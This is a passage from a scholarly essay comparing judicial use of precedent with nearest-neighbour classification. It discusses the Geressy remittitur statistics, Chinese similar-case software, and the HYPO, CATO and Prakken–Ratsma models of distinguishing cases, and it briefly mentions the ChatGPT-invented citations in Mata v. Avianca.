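The facts of a precedent-setting case can mislead a court even if they are all true. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), argues that judges who make a rule while deciding a dispute tend to treat that dispute as typical. He draws on three findings from psychology. People overestimate how common an event is when an example comes easily to mind (availability). The first example they consider pulls their later estimates towards it (anchoring). A description that emphasises some features leads them to focus on those features elsewhere (issue framing). Schauer also thinks that having to decide the case makes it harder for a judge to consider other cases.

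Schauer's main example is *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama official had won a libel judgment over an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement. The Supreme Court overturned it and held that public officials cannot win such suits unless the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Schauer doubts that the justices would have written such a protective rule if a less threatening official had sued over something else, and notes that no other country had adopted it in the following forty years. He doesn't claim the rule is wrong. He also can't show what the Court would have done with different facts, so *Sullivan* illustrates his argument more than it tests it.

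Rachlinski, in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006), accepts much of this and describes an experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon. They asked people to decide a libel claim over an internet post, which involved judging whether an online bulletin board is like a newspaper. Some participants read good things about the defendant's character and others read bad things. The description affected their verdicts, and participants also adjusted how similar they thought bulletin boards and newspapers were to suit the result they wanted.

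Rachlinski doubts, however, that legislatures do better overall. Appeal judges work from a transcript, away from the emotion of a trial. Courts in different states try different rules, and lawyers can later see which ones worked. Courts also see the same problem from both sides, since a consumer may sue a business over a contract one year and a business may sue a consumer over a similar contract the next. Legislatures can be swayed by a vivid case too. After chemical waste leaked into homes at Love Canal in New York State, Congress passed a clean-up law that suited a residential neighbourhood polluted by a single company that could afford the clean-up. It worked badly at sites where the land was empty or most of the polluters were bankrupt. Rachlinski compares this to overfitting, in which a statistical model matches its original data so closely that it predicts new cases badly. Sherwin,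 who also replied to Schauer, argues that comparing the new case with earlier ones helps judges correct for the influence of the facts in front of them.

In training data, the counterpart of an unrepresentative precedent is an outlier, a stored case unlike most others of its kind. With *k* = 1, an outlier decides only the cases that lie closer to it than to any other stored case, and a larger *k* usually lets ordinary cases outvote it. A legal rule can travel further. The one in *Sullivan* applies to libel suits by public officials who have nothing to do with civil rights. (Under the a fortiori rule, too, a single odd case can control a large part of a dataset.)

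A typical, accurately described precedent can still mislead a court that overlooks a relevant difference. In *Smith*, the Court emphasised that Alaska left people on the register free to move house and change jobs, and did not make them report updates in person. Many later laws restricted where people could live and work. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, lower courts kept relying "rather unthinkingly" on *Smith* when they upheld these harsher laws. The Sixth Circuit, however, noticed the difference and distinguished *Smith*. In a passage reproduced in the ACLU of Michigan's *Does v. Snyder* (2017), it called Michigan's scheme "altogether different from and more troubling than" Alaska's.

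For a nearest-neighbour classifier, this is a fault in the distance measure. Suppose a program describes each registration law by its list of crimes, the length of registration and whether the public can see the register. Without a column for housing restrictions, Michigan's law may look almost identical to Alaska's. Adding more cases would not help, because their descriptions would leave out housing restrictions too. Somebody has to add the column and give it enough weight in the distance measure.

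The 80% figure is a different kind of problem, because it would be false even if two cases matched perfectly. It most resembles a wrong label in training data. The resemblance is loose, since the figure was a supporting fact in *McKune* rather than the outcome, but both errors persist because people reuse the record without checking its source.

Repetition makes such an error look better supported than it is. Suppose that one stored label in ten is wrong and that a focus case's five nearest neighbours should all have the same label. If the errors are independent, the majority of the five will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If somebody copied all five labels from a single source, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, as often as one neighbour alone. The opinions that quoted *Smith* for the risk resemble the copied labels, so a judge who found ninety of them would have learned little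 more about recidivism than a judge who found one.

### Does precedent change what judges decide?

The number of opinions quoting a phrase does not show how many outcomes depended on it, because a judge may reach a result for other reasons and then look for a precedent to support it. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested this in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). They gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in an international war-crimes case. They varied whether a precedent supported the conviction or weighed against it, and whether the defendant was likeable, which was legally irrelevant.

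The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the defendant's character did. The share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's character, so readers could not have learned from them what had made the difference.

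With only 31 judges, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and the precedent was deliberately weak. For *Judges in the Lab* (2021), Spamann and colleagues ran a larger version with 299 judges from seven countries, including the United States, India, France and China. This time the precedent went against the defendant, favoured him or strongly favoured him. Its effect was barely detectable, and the researchers estimated it to be smaller than the effects of the defendant's character and of an irrelevant suggested sentence. The precedent influenced judges from common-law countries no more than it influenced the others.

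In both experiments, the precedent came from the international tribunal, not from a higher court that the judges normally had to obey. The results therefore provide little evidence of how a trial judge would treat a clear Supreme Court ruling. In *Slaughter*, the lower courts followed a precedent even though the Supreme Court had already hinted that it might abandon it. The experiments are more relevant to a loose phrase like "frightening and high", which no court had to follow. Some of the judges who quoted it might have upheld the same laws without it.

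In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the 2016 materials to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and the defendant's character did not, the reverse of what happened with the judges. Law students given the same case had decided more like the model. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting it to decide more like the judges, but none worked. Resistance to irrelevant sympathy is attractive, but a decision-maker that gives precedent more weight is also more likely to err when the precedent is wrong. The experiment didn't test whether the model could tell a sound precedent from a bad one.

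### What the courts' checks catch

Courts have several safeguards against misleading precedents. The opposing lawyer can argue that a cited case differs from the current one or does not exist. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who knows of a controlling court's decision directly contrary to their client's position must disclose it if the other side has not. An AI display can similarly show examples of rival answers. The losing side can appeal, and a high enough court can overrule the precedent.

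These checks work well against citations to cases that do not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a passenger suing an airline cited several decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find the decisions. The judge could not find them either and ordered copies, and the passenger's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Invented material has continued to appear in court filings. A public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, listed several hundred court decisions dealing with such material by the end of 2025, though it can include only inventions that somebody noticed.

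A missed difference is harder to find because someone has to read both cases, but the losing side has good reason to do so. The challengers in Michigan did, and they won. An unrepresentative case may take longer to recognize, since it often looks unusual only once ordinary cases come up under the same rule. Later courts with the authority to narrow the rule can then do so.

The checks did much less to stop the figure in *McKune*. At a trial, an expert witness has to be qualified and can face cross-examination. Ellman and Ellman doubt that the counsellor would have qualified as an expert on recidivism, and if the figure reached the Court through the Solicitor General's brief, nobody had the chance to question him. Lile's case was mainly about self-incrimination, so his lawyers had more pressing things to argue about than a footnote to a treatment manual. Lawyers have a duty to disclose contrary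 legal authority, but that duty does not extend to contrary statistics. Rachlinski singles out the Supreme Court as the place where such errors are hardest to fix, because no higher court can correct them and there is no equal court whose decisions can be compared with its own.

Overruling would be an awkward remedy because the 80% figure was a statement of fact and never bound anyone. If the Court overruled *Smith*, the statement would remain in all the opinions that quote it. To find the problem, a lawyer would have to follow the citation from *Smith* to *McKune*, then to the manual, and then to the magazine, and notice that the magazine gave no source. Checking the quotations would not reveal the problem, because they are accurate and the cases are real.

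## Checking a decision against comparable cases: Geressy v. Digital Equipment

The judges who quoted *Smith* on recidivism relied on a single earlier opinion. A court can also compare a decision with several dozen earlier ones to see whether it is out of line. New York judges do this when a party challenges the size of a jury's award, and in 1997 a federal judge in the state used arithmetic to make the comparison. This is about as close as common-law practice comes to a nearest-neighbour check, although a judge chose the comparable cases, whereas software would use a distance formula.

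### The New York standard

Until 1986, New York judges changed a jury's award only if its size shocked the conscience. That year the legislature told the state's appeal courts to intervene whenever an award "deviates materially from what would be reasonable compensation". *"Deviates Materially" Standard of Review* (Montes and Beatty, 2014) discusses the change in the context of rapidly rising awards, including one for pain and suffering worth almost $130 million in 2013 money. When a judge finds an award too high, the plaintiff can accept a lower figure, called a remittitur, or face a new trial.

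Economists can estimate lost wages and future medical bills, but nobody can estimate the value of pain that way, so New York courts look at what plaintiffs received for it in similar cases. In *Gasperini v. Center for Humanities* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court required federal judges to apply the same standard to claims under New York law.

Judge Jack Weinstein had to apply that ruling the following year, in *Geressy v. Digital Equipment Corp.* (1997). He pointed out that the state appeal court for his area could expect more than a thousand cases a year, which gave its judges a sense of typical awards. His own district had about thirty judges, and juries there returned verdicts in only 35 injury cases in 1996, so he needed a more explicit method.

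### Three awards, three comparison groups

Patricia Geressy, Jill Jackson and Jeannette Rotolo were secretaries who blamed a Digital keyboard for repetitive stress injuries to their hands and arms. The jury decided that Digital should have warned them. Geressy, who had very little use of either hand after four operations, won $5,345,000, of which $3,490,000 was for pain and suffering.

Weinstein first chose the comparison cases. The opinion lists more than eighty candidates. He considered the injury, its cause, the treatment and the effect on the person's life, and preferred cases from the same area because juries' ideas of a reasonable sum vary from place to place. He excluded many candidates because the record gave only a lump sum, with no separate figure for pain.

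Digital objected to cases involving reflex sympathetic dystrophy, a syndrome of constant burning pain, because no doctor had diagnosed it in Geressy with reasonable certainty. Weinstein rejected the objection, saying "it is the symptoms that hurt", but he placed only four of the ten cases on his list that involved the syndrome in Geressy's group. He left out *Summerville*, for example, in which a man developed the syndrome after an off-duty police officer mistakenly shot him during a bank robbery. Weinstein distinguished the case much as a judge distinguishes a precedent, because he thought the event and its consequences were too different from Geressy's. He conceded that his decisions about which cases were comparable were "somewhat arbitrary".

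He ended up with 27 cases for Geressy. Their average award for pain and suffering was $747,372, and the standard deviation was $606,873. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the average, and Weinstein took the top of that range as his limit:

$747,372 + (2 × $606,873) ≈ $1,961,119

Weinstein rounded this limit to $2 million and Geressy's award to $3.5 million, so the reduction would have been $1.5 million. A limit of one standard deviation would have been about $1.35 million. Weinstein thought the legislature's wish to control awards favoured the lower limit and the constitutional right to a jury favoured the higher one.

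He made separate groups of cases for the other two women, whose injuries were less disabling. The sizes of their groups below come from the case list, and the cases on it give the same averages he calculated.

| Plaintiff | Jury's award for pain and suffering | Comparison cases | Average | Standard deviation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geressy | $3,490,000 | 27 | $747,372 | $606,873 | $1,961,119 |
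| Jackson | $43,000 | 16 | $147,925 | $119,371 | $386,668 |
| Rotolo | $100,000 | 22 | $404,214 | $465,489 | $1,335,192 |

Only Geressy's award failed the check, but Weinstein ordered a new trial in her case for a different reason. A 1993 medical report, which Digital obtained only after the verdict, had concluded that her work did not cause her symptoms. He dismissed Jackson's claim because she had sued too late, and he let Rotolo's award stand. He called the statistics "illustrative only" and wanted expert statisticians involved before anyone relied on the figures.

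The New York standard covers awards that are too low as well as too high, but a check using two standard deviations could never find one too low. Two standard deviations below the average is a negative number in all three groups, so the range starts at zero. Weinstein also considered whether Jackson's $43,000 was too small under a limit of one standard deviation. He compared it with a floor of $59,000, but the floor in his own appendix is $28,554, which is below her award.

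### How the choice of cases moves the limit

Because the opinion lists each case with its award, anyone can redo the calculation with a different group.

| Comparison group for Geressy | Cases | Average | Standard deviation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weinstein's group | 27 | $747,000 | $607,000 | $1.96 million |
| Without its three largest awards | 24 | $611,000 | $489,000 | $1.59 million |
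| With *Summerville* ($5.06 million) added | 28 | $901,000 | $1.01 million | $2.92 million |
| With *Summerville* and *Sladick* ($7.5 million) added | 29 | $1.13 million | $1.58 million | $4.28 million |
| Only the nine cases he used for all three women | 9 | $155,000 | $113,000 | $0.38 million |

*Sladick* concerned a man who lost a leg after a vehicle hit him at an airport. With both extra cases in the group, Geressy would have kept her whole award. With only the nine shared cases, which mostly involve hand and wrist injuries, she would have lost almost nine-tenths of it. A very large award raises the limit by increasing both the average and the spread, which the formula doubles. Weinstein excluded every listed award above $2 million. He gave a sensible reason each time, but those exclusions affected the limit more than the choice of 27 cases over 24.

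The limit also depends on the formula used to set it. In *Calculating Remittiturs*, the statistician Joseph Kadane shows that the 27 awards do not follow a bell curve. He prefers to estimate directly the figure that 95% of comparable awards would fall below, which comes to $1.93 million, very near Weinstein's limit. He also describes a proposal by Haug and Steinmeyer to use a bound that holds for any distribution with a given average and spread. Their limit is $3.48 million, so Geressy would have lost about $12,000.

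Kadane's other objections concern the data. Parties settle many claims confidentially, and experienced plaintiffs' lawyers told him that the best cases, with the worst injuries, settle for extremely large sums, which would make the awards on record too low a guide. If weak claims are the ones that settle, the recorded awards are too high a guide. Weinstein also compared awards from different years without adjusting for inflation. Merjian (2020) makes the same complaint in an article on compensation for discrimination, and argues that New York City's Human Rights Commission has profoundly undervalued the harm people suffer.

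That criticism applies to the whole method, not just the inflation adjustment, because the method treats past awards as correct. Using reduced awards as comparisons can also make later high awards look more extreme than the juries' original figures would. Suppose a court had cut Geressy's award to $2 million and a later judge added her case to the 27. The limit for the next plaintiff would be $2.07 million, compared with $2.42 million if the judge had added the $3.49 million that the jury chose.

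In *Donlon*, a 2001 decision quoted in a document from the New York Courts, a state appeal court said that comparing cases involves finding relevant factual similarities and applying "reasoned judgment". It did not expect the results to be mathematically precise.

Kadane still considers the use of many decided cases an advance. Each side can propose cases and attack the other's, as Digital did over the pain syndrome. A judge who announced that $3.49 million was excessive without citing cases would have made the same choices about what to compare, but Digital and Geressy could not have argued about them one by one. Readers can see the mistake about Jackson's floor only because Weinstein printed his figures.

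### Similar-case search in China

China's courts have a comparable check. Earlier decisions there are generally not binding, but the Supreme People's Court publishes "guiding cases" that judges should refer to. In July 2020 it issued guidance on searching for similar cases, to make judgments more consistent. According to the Library of Congress's summary, *China* (2020), a judge must search when the legal principles are unclear, when the case is going to a panel of judges or the court's adjudication committee, or when a court leader asks for it. The judge starts with guiding cases, then moves through other decisions of the Supreme People's Court, the provincial high court, the next court up and the judge's own court, stopping at the first level that yields a match. Apart from guiding cases, recent decisions take priority.

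The guidance defines similar cases by their basic facts, the points in dispute or the legal issues, so a surface resemblance is not enough. If a party relies on a guiding case, the court must state in its judgment whether it referred to the case and why, but it may respond less formally to other cases. The blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, in *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020), stresses that this does not make China a common-law country. It adds that the judge's search report can go into an internal trial report, which the parties and their lawyers cannot see.

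Courts have also developed software that compares a judge's draft with earlier judgments. The Diplomat (2019) described early versions as an "abnormal judgment warning". According to Fan Chuanming's *被敞视的法官* ("The Judge Under Watch", 2024), the software predicts a result from similar cases and alerts the court's leaders when a draft departs substantially from it. By the end of 2021, 3,256 courts had systems that automatically suggested similar cases, though that figure does not show how many also issued warnings.

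In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo (2026) found through fieldwork that before judges can depart from similar cases, they must justify doing so to the court's leadership. Court authorities often decide internally what counts as similar. One provincial high court described the change as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Weinstein, by contrast, required the party attacking an unusual award to show that it was unreasonable.

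Fan explains why judges might follow the software even when they think it is wrong. Their promotions and bonuses depend partly on measured performance, so they are safest using less discretion and matching the expected result. Fan calls this a formal uniformity produced by supervision and cost, and contrasts it with the coherence that comes from judges reasoning well about each case. Luo reports that judges start from the recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it.

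Evidence on accuracy is much thinner than evidence on use. Fan cites a figure of at least 90% accuracy for the courts' decision-support software, but this was an official target to reach by 2025. According to Zheng, in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, Shenzhen's courts reported handling 50% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 with an AI system, which measures output rather than accuracy.

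The most detailed figures come from Shanghai's "206" system, which suggests similar cases and likely sentences to prosecutors and judges. Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, found that cases took 23% less time with it. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with its help, compared with 65.6% of the others. The higher rate may mean that the recommendations were better, but prosecutors and judges who consult the same past sentences will agree more often whether or not those sentences were fair. Wu and Lin also saw prosecutors anchor on the suggested sentence and struggle to depart from it when the facts justified a different one. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often do not know that the prosecution is using it. Wu and Lin suggest, among other remedies, that judges form their own opinion first, which is the order Chen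 and colleagues used in their experiment.

In March 2026, Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear responsibility for judgments (Caixin Global, 2026). This may offer limited reassurance to a judge who has to explain every departure to a superior.

### Unusual sentences and wrong ones

In *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The Limits of Sentencing Discretion"), Wu Yuhao (2021) analysed nearly 50,000 criminal judgments from Beijing for five kinds of offence. Which judge heard the case explained only 5–11% of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed near the collective pattern, and very few departed from it across several offences. Wu Yuhao proposes concentrating on those few. This seems more promising than an alert on every unusual draft, since a judge's harshness across many cases is harder to explain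 by the facts of any one of them.

In *人工智能辅助法官决策研究* ("Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making"), another group trained a neural network on 460,486 records to predict sentences and flag those far from the prediction. Legal experts then examined two of the flagged cases, which can illustrate how the method works but are too few to establish how often a flagged sentence is wrong.

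That rate matters. Suppose a court passes 1,000 sentences, of which 50 are wrong. Twenty of those are far from the usual sentence, and the other 30 repeat a mistake that the comparison cases share. Another 40 sentences are unusual for a good reason. A perfect detector of unusual sentences would flag 60 and miss 30 of the 50 errors. A judge who changed every flagged sentence to the usual one would correct 20 sentences but make 40 correct ones wrong, raising the number of errors from 50 to 70. Later searches could then return those 40 new errors as comparison cases.

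Zhou Shaohua (2020), in *刑事案件"同案同判"的理性审视* ("A Rational Look at 'Like Judgments in Like Cases'"), argues that no two criminal cases are wholly alike, so some differences between sentences are justified. The test is whether the punishment is still in proportion to the crime. An alert cannot show this, because it measures only the distance from other sentences. Weinstein allowed for justified differences by asking whether any unusual factors set Geressy's case apart before he applied his limit, and he found none.

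A result that looks ordinary can also be wrong. Rotolo's $100,000 was well inside her range, but in *Rotolo v. Digital Equipment Corporation* (1998) a federal appeals court threw out her whole judgment and ordered a new trial. Her lawyer had shown the jury an internal Apple video in which consultants linked keyboards to such injuries. The consultants had not testified, so Digital could not cross-examine them, and the court was not confident that the jury would have reached the same verdict without the video. The court did not discuss Weinstein's method. His comparison cases could not have revealed the problem, because somebody had paid the injured person in all of them, and most did not involve keyboards. In another trial, Tech Monitor reported, a jury rejected the claims of nine people who blamed Digital's keyboards. The company's lawyer said such claims had failed in 30 of 31 attempts.

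## Trade-secret cases: distinguishing as a computable procedure

Judge Weinstein's formula measured how far Geressy's award lay from the comparison awards, but he did not use it to choose those awards. He left out *Summerville* for reasons he could give only in words. Since the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have tried to turn that kind of reasoning into a procedure a computer can follow. Much of their work concerns American trade-secret law, where courts weigh many facts on each side.

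A company suing over a trade secret must show that the information was valuable and that the company made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. It must also show that the defendant either used the information knowing it was confidential or obtained it by dubious means, such as deception or bribery. Defendants usually answer that the information was available from legitimate sources, or that they developed the product themselves.

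### HYPO and CATO

Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented the program HYPO in 1987. In *HYPO'S Legacy*, Bench-Capon uses the cases behind *MacPherson* to explain a difficulty it faced. The scaffold, the coffee urn and the car in those cases had little in common except a hidden danger. A program that compared raw facts would miss that similarity, so HYPO compares cases on 13 dimensions chosen for their importance in trade-secret law.

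A dimension is a graded fact that favours the plaintiff more towards one end of its range and the defendant more towards the other. One of HYPO's dimensions is the number of people to whom the plaintiff voluntarily disclosed the secret. Another ranks security measures on eight levels, from minimal measures to non-disclosure agreements with employees. Some dimensions are much cruder. A bribe helps the plaintiff, but the absence of one doesn't help the defendant, so that dimension applies only when someone paid a bribe.

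Cases described this way are points in a space, but Bench-Capon gives two reasons why finding the nearest one didn't suit HYPO. HYPO was meant to model how lawyers reason, and they don't reason that way. Statistical methods also need hundreds or thousands of cases, and HYPO had 33.

HYPO instead produces an argument in three steps. In *USM Corp v Marson Fastener Corp*, a 1979 case about blind rivets, it has the plaintiff, USM, cite *Space Aero v Darling*, which a plaintiff won. The defendant distinguishes that precedent by pointing out that USM had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, whereas the plaintiff in *Space Aero* had not. The defendant also cites two counterexamples that defendants won, *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries*. The plaintiff then tries to distinguish the counterexamples, emphasises any strengths of its own case, and looks for a precedent that a plaintiff won despite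 the same weakness.

HYPO ranks one precedent above another only if the first shares with the current case every dimension that the second shares, plus at least one more. *Space Aero* shares three dimensions with the rivet case and *Automated Systems* shares two, but those two are not both among the three. Neither precedent outranks the other, so the defendant may use *Automated Systems* as a counterexample.

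Ashley and his student Vincent Aleven later built CATO to teach law students how to distinguish cases. It covers 148 cases and replaces HYPO's dimensions with 26 factors, yes-or-no facts that each always favour one side. For example, "Defendant paid an employee to switch jobs" favours the plaintiff, and "the information was known to competitors" favours the defendant. Factors make cases easy to compare, but somebody has to decide in advance at what point a graded fact starts to favour the other side. CATO's analysts counted every level of security above the lowest in the plaintiff's favour, whereas in HYPO the parties could argue about which side a given level favoured.

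Students had to learn that many differences between cases don't help the side that raises them. Suppose the plaintiff cites a precedent. The defendant can distinguish it by pointing to a factor favouring the plaintiff that only the precedent has, or a factor favouring the defendant that only the new case has. If the new case instead has an extra factor favouring the plaintiff, or lacks one that favoured the defendant in the precedent, the plaintiff's position is stronger than it was in the precedent, so the defendant gains nothing by mentioning the difference.

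CATO also helps students judge how much a usable distinction matters. It arranges the factors in a hierarchy beneath more abstract ones. For example, deception and bribery both support a finding that the defendant used questionable means. If the precedent involved deception and the new case involves bribery, the plaintiff can downplay the difference because bribery supports the same finding. If nothing in the new case replaces the missing factor, the defendant can emphasise the distinction.

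### Relevant differences

HYPO and CATO generate arguments for both sides but do not determine when a court must follow a precedent. Horty's result model does so with an a fortiori constraint. A court must reach the precedent's outcome in a focus case if that case has every factor that favoured the outcome in the precedent and no factor against it that the precedent lacked. Any remaining differences only make the focus case stronger for that outcome.

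In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) restate the constraint as a property of a classifier. If the classifier gives a case some outcome, adding factors for that outcome or removing factors against it must not change the outcome. They prove that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier with this property reproduces the outcomes of all its cases.

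*A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma, 2022) uses the result model to examine the outputs of machine-learning systems. The precedents come from the training data, and the system's output is the outcome of the focus case. The paper's definition of a relevant difference depends on whether the precedent *c* and the focus case *f* have the same outcome. In the table, "pro" means the factors that favour a case's own outcome, "con" means the factors against it, and *X* \ *Y* means the factors in *X* that are not in *Y*.

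| Outcomes of *c* and *f* | Factors for the precedent's outcome that the focus case lacks | Factors against the precedent's outcome that are new in the focus case |
|---|---|---|
| Same | pro(*c*) \ pro(*f*) | con(*f*) \ con(*c*) |
| Opposite | pro(*c*) \ con(*f*) | pro(*f*) \ con(*c*) |

A difference is relevant if it makes the focus case weaker than the precedent for the precedent's outcome. The relevant differences are all the entries in the applicable row. The formulas differ between rows because "pro" and "con" swap sides when the outcomes are opposite, but the test is the same. If a precedent has no relevant differences from the focus case, it forces its outcome in that case.

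Their running example uses six of the trade-secret factors, two precedents and a focus case called F1.

| Factor | Favours | *c1* (plaintiff won) | *c2* (defendant won) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant deceived the plaintiff | plaintiff | yes | no | no |
| Defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee | plaintiff | no | yes | yes |
| Plaintiff took security measures | plaintiff | yes | no | yes |
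| Information was obtainable elsewhere | defendant | yes | yes | no |
| Product could be reverse-engineered | defendant | no | no | yes |
| Plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders | defendant | yes | yes | yes |

F1 differs from *c1* in four factors. Two of the differences help the plaintiff, because F1 has a bribe that *c1* lacked and F1's information was not available elsewhere. The other two are relevant because they hurt the plaintiff. F1 lacks the deception in *c1*, and its product can be reverse-engineered. So *c1* does not force a win for the plaintiff.

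F1 differs from *c2* in three factors. The possibility of reverse-engineering helps the defendant, who won *c2*, so it is not a relevant difference. The other two differences hurt the defendant, because F1 has security measures that *c2* lacked and the information is not obtainable elsewhere, whereas in *c2* it was. So *c2* does not force a win for the defendant either, and a court could decide F1 for either side without contradicting a precedent.

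If each yes is coded as 1 and each no as 0, the Euclidean distance from F1 is 2 to *c1* and about 1.7 to *c2*, so a nearest-neighbour program would copy *c2* and predict that the defendant wins. The distance counts every difference equally, but under the law of precedent it matters which side each difference helps.

Two variations on *c1* show that a case's similarity to a precedent doesn't determine whether the precedent binds. In the first, the defendant also bribed an employee, the information was not obtainable elsewhere, and the plaintiff told no outsiders. All three differences help the plaintiff, so *c1* requires a decision for the plaintiff. The second variation differs from *c1* only in that the product can be reverse-engineered. It is much closer to *c1*, but the defendant can distinguish *c1* because that one difference helps the defendant.

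Prakken and Ratsma also prove that when two precedents with opposite outcomes both have relevant differences from the focus case, neither set of differences contains the other. The sets cannot even overlap. If the plaintiff won the precedent, the only relevant differences are plaintiff's factors that the focus case lacks and defendant's factors that the focus case has but the precedent doesn't. The reverse holds if the defendant won. The two lists therefore cannot show which precedent is the better guide, so someone has to weigh the differences.

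Horty's other version, the reason model, takes into account the reason the judge gave. Liu and colleagues suppose that the judge in *c1* relied only on the deception. A later plaintiff whom the defendant had deceived would then win even without security measures, as long as the case had no new factors favouring the defendant. Under the result model, the missing security measures would be a relevant difference. Van Woerkom and colleagues apply the result model to training data, whose labels come without reasons.

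### Playing out the dialogue

Suppose a classifier has predicted a win for the plaintiff in F1. Prakken and Ratsma's method sets out an argument between a proponent, who defends the prediction, and an opponent. The proponent must start with a precedent that has the predicted outcome and shares with F1 at least one factor favouring that outcome. It must also be a best precedent, which means that no other precedent with that outcome has relevant differences from F1 that are a proper subset of its own. Here the only candidate is *c1*.

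The opponent can attack *c1* by pointing out that the defendant in F1 did not deceive the plaintiff, or that F1's product, unlike the one in *c1*, can be reverse-engineered. The opponent can also cite *c2* as a counterexample, because the defendant won it.

The proponent replies to the point about deception that bribery can take its place, since both are questionable ways of getting a secret. This reply alters the precedent *c1* so that the defendant bribed an employee instead of deceiving the plaintiff, and the plaintiff still won. The proponent replies to the point about reverse-engineering that it can take the place of the information being obtainable elsewhere, since outsiders could have learned the secret either way. The altered *c1* now has a bribe, security measures, a product that can be reverse-engineered and a disclosure to outsiders, which are exactly the facts of F1.

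The proponent can now answer *c2* with the altered *c1*, which has no relevant differences from F1. The opponent has no moves left, so the proponent wins.

No court decided the altered case, so the prediction follows only if the reviewer accepts two assumptions. The first is that the plaintiff in *c1* would still have won if the defendant had used bribery instead of deception. The second is that the plaintiff would still have won if the product could be reverse-engineered but the information was not obtainable elsewhere. A reviewer who knows trade-secret law can judge both. For example, a reviewer who thinks deceiving a company is much worse than bribing one of its employees has a specific reason to doubt the prediction.

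The proponent could instead balance factors against each other. F1 lacks the deception, but its information was not obtainable elsewhere, and the proponent can claim that these two changes cancel out. The proponent can also claim that the new bribe cancels the new possibility of reverse-engineering. Prakken and Ratsma suggest that such a claim could rest on valuing honesty above economic competition. The output is the same, but the reviewer has to accept different assumptions.

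A reviewer could also ask for the dialogue defending the opposite prediction. The proponent would cite *c2*, and the opponent would object that F1 has security measures and that its information was not obtainable elsewhere. The only new fact favouring the defendant is that the product can be reverse-engineered. If the proponent uses that fact to replace "obtainable elsewhere", nothing new remains to offset the security measures, so the proponent has to count the same fact twice or claim that security measures make no difference. In this example, the plaintiff's win is therefore easier to defend than the defendant's, although *c2* is the nearer case.

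The reasons for the method's assumptions have to come from outside it. Something like CATO's hierarchy could justify treating bribery and deception as substitutes, or a user could explain why one fact outweighs another.

Apart from counterexamples, cases with dimensions allow only one kind of attack and one kind of reply. The opponent lists every dimension on which the focus case is worse than the precedent for the predicted outcome, and the proponent claims that the dimensions on which it is better make up for them. Prakken and Ratsma rework F1 in this form, grading the level of security and the number of people told. The plaintiff in *c1* restricted visitors' entry, whereas the plaintiff in F1 only controlled access to the premises, which is a step lower on their scale. This difference, which the yes-or-no version left out, hurts the plaintiff in F1. However, that plaintiff told only 10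 outsiders, compared with 20 in *c1*, which now counts in the plaintiff's favour.

### Ages and prior offences

The same rule explains why van Woerkom and colleagues leave the 45-year-old with 7 prior offences undecided. They assume that the risk of reoffending falls with age and rises with the number of priors. A low-risk precedent therefore forces a low-risk label for anyone at least as old with no more priors, and a high-risk precedent forces a high-risk label for anyone no older with at least as many.

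| Precedent | Label | What weakens that label for the 45-year-old with 7 priors | What could make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 30, 1 prior | low | 6 more priors | 15 years older |
| Age 35, 5 priors | low | 2 more priors | 10 years older |
| Age 45, 4 priors | low | 3 more priors | nothing |
| Age 30, 2 priors | high | 15 years older | 5 more priors |
| Age 35, 7 priors | high | 10 years older | nothing |
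| Age 40, 3 priors | high | 5 years older | 4 more priors |

The person in the focus case has more priors than anyone in the low-risk precedents, which supports a high-risk decision. He is also older than anyone in the high-risk precedents, which supports a low-risk one. Every precedent can therefore be distinguished, and none of them forces either outcome.

In the opening section, the nearest neighbour was the other 45-year-old when age was in years, and the 35-year-old with 7 priors when age was in decades. These are the two precedents with nothing in the last column. Each is close because it matches the focus case exactly on one dimension, but that leaves nothing to offset the difference on the other. To defend a high-risk prediction with the 35-year-old, the proponent would have to say that ten years of age do not matter. With the more distant 40-year-old, the proponent could argue that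 four more offences outweigh five more years, which is a trade-off a reviewer can at least discuss.

The rule also doesn't choose among the three precedents for each label. All three high-risk precedents count as best because they differ from the focus case on the same dimension, though by different amounts, and the definition compares only which dimensions differ.

A nearest-neighbour program can also predict the wrong outcome when the precedents force one. For example, the nearest neighbour of a 34-year-old with 5 priors is the 35-year-old with 5 priors, who has a low-risk label, so the program predicts low risk. But the 34-year-old is younger and has more priors than the 40-year-old with 3 priors, who has a high-risk label, so under the a fortiori rule his label must be high too. No low-risk precedent forces the opposite. The 35-year-old's label does not apply to him under the rule because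 he is a year younger, and being younger counts towards high risk.

The 35-year-old with 5 priors is also younger than the 40-year-old and has more priors, so under the rule he should have been labelled high-risk too. As van Woerkom and colleagues point out, this makes the case base inconsistent. The rule shows that the two labels conflict, but not which one is wrong. If the 40-year-old's label is wrong, the 34-year-old's high-risk label is based on an error.

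### A justification of the output

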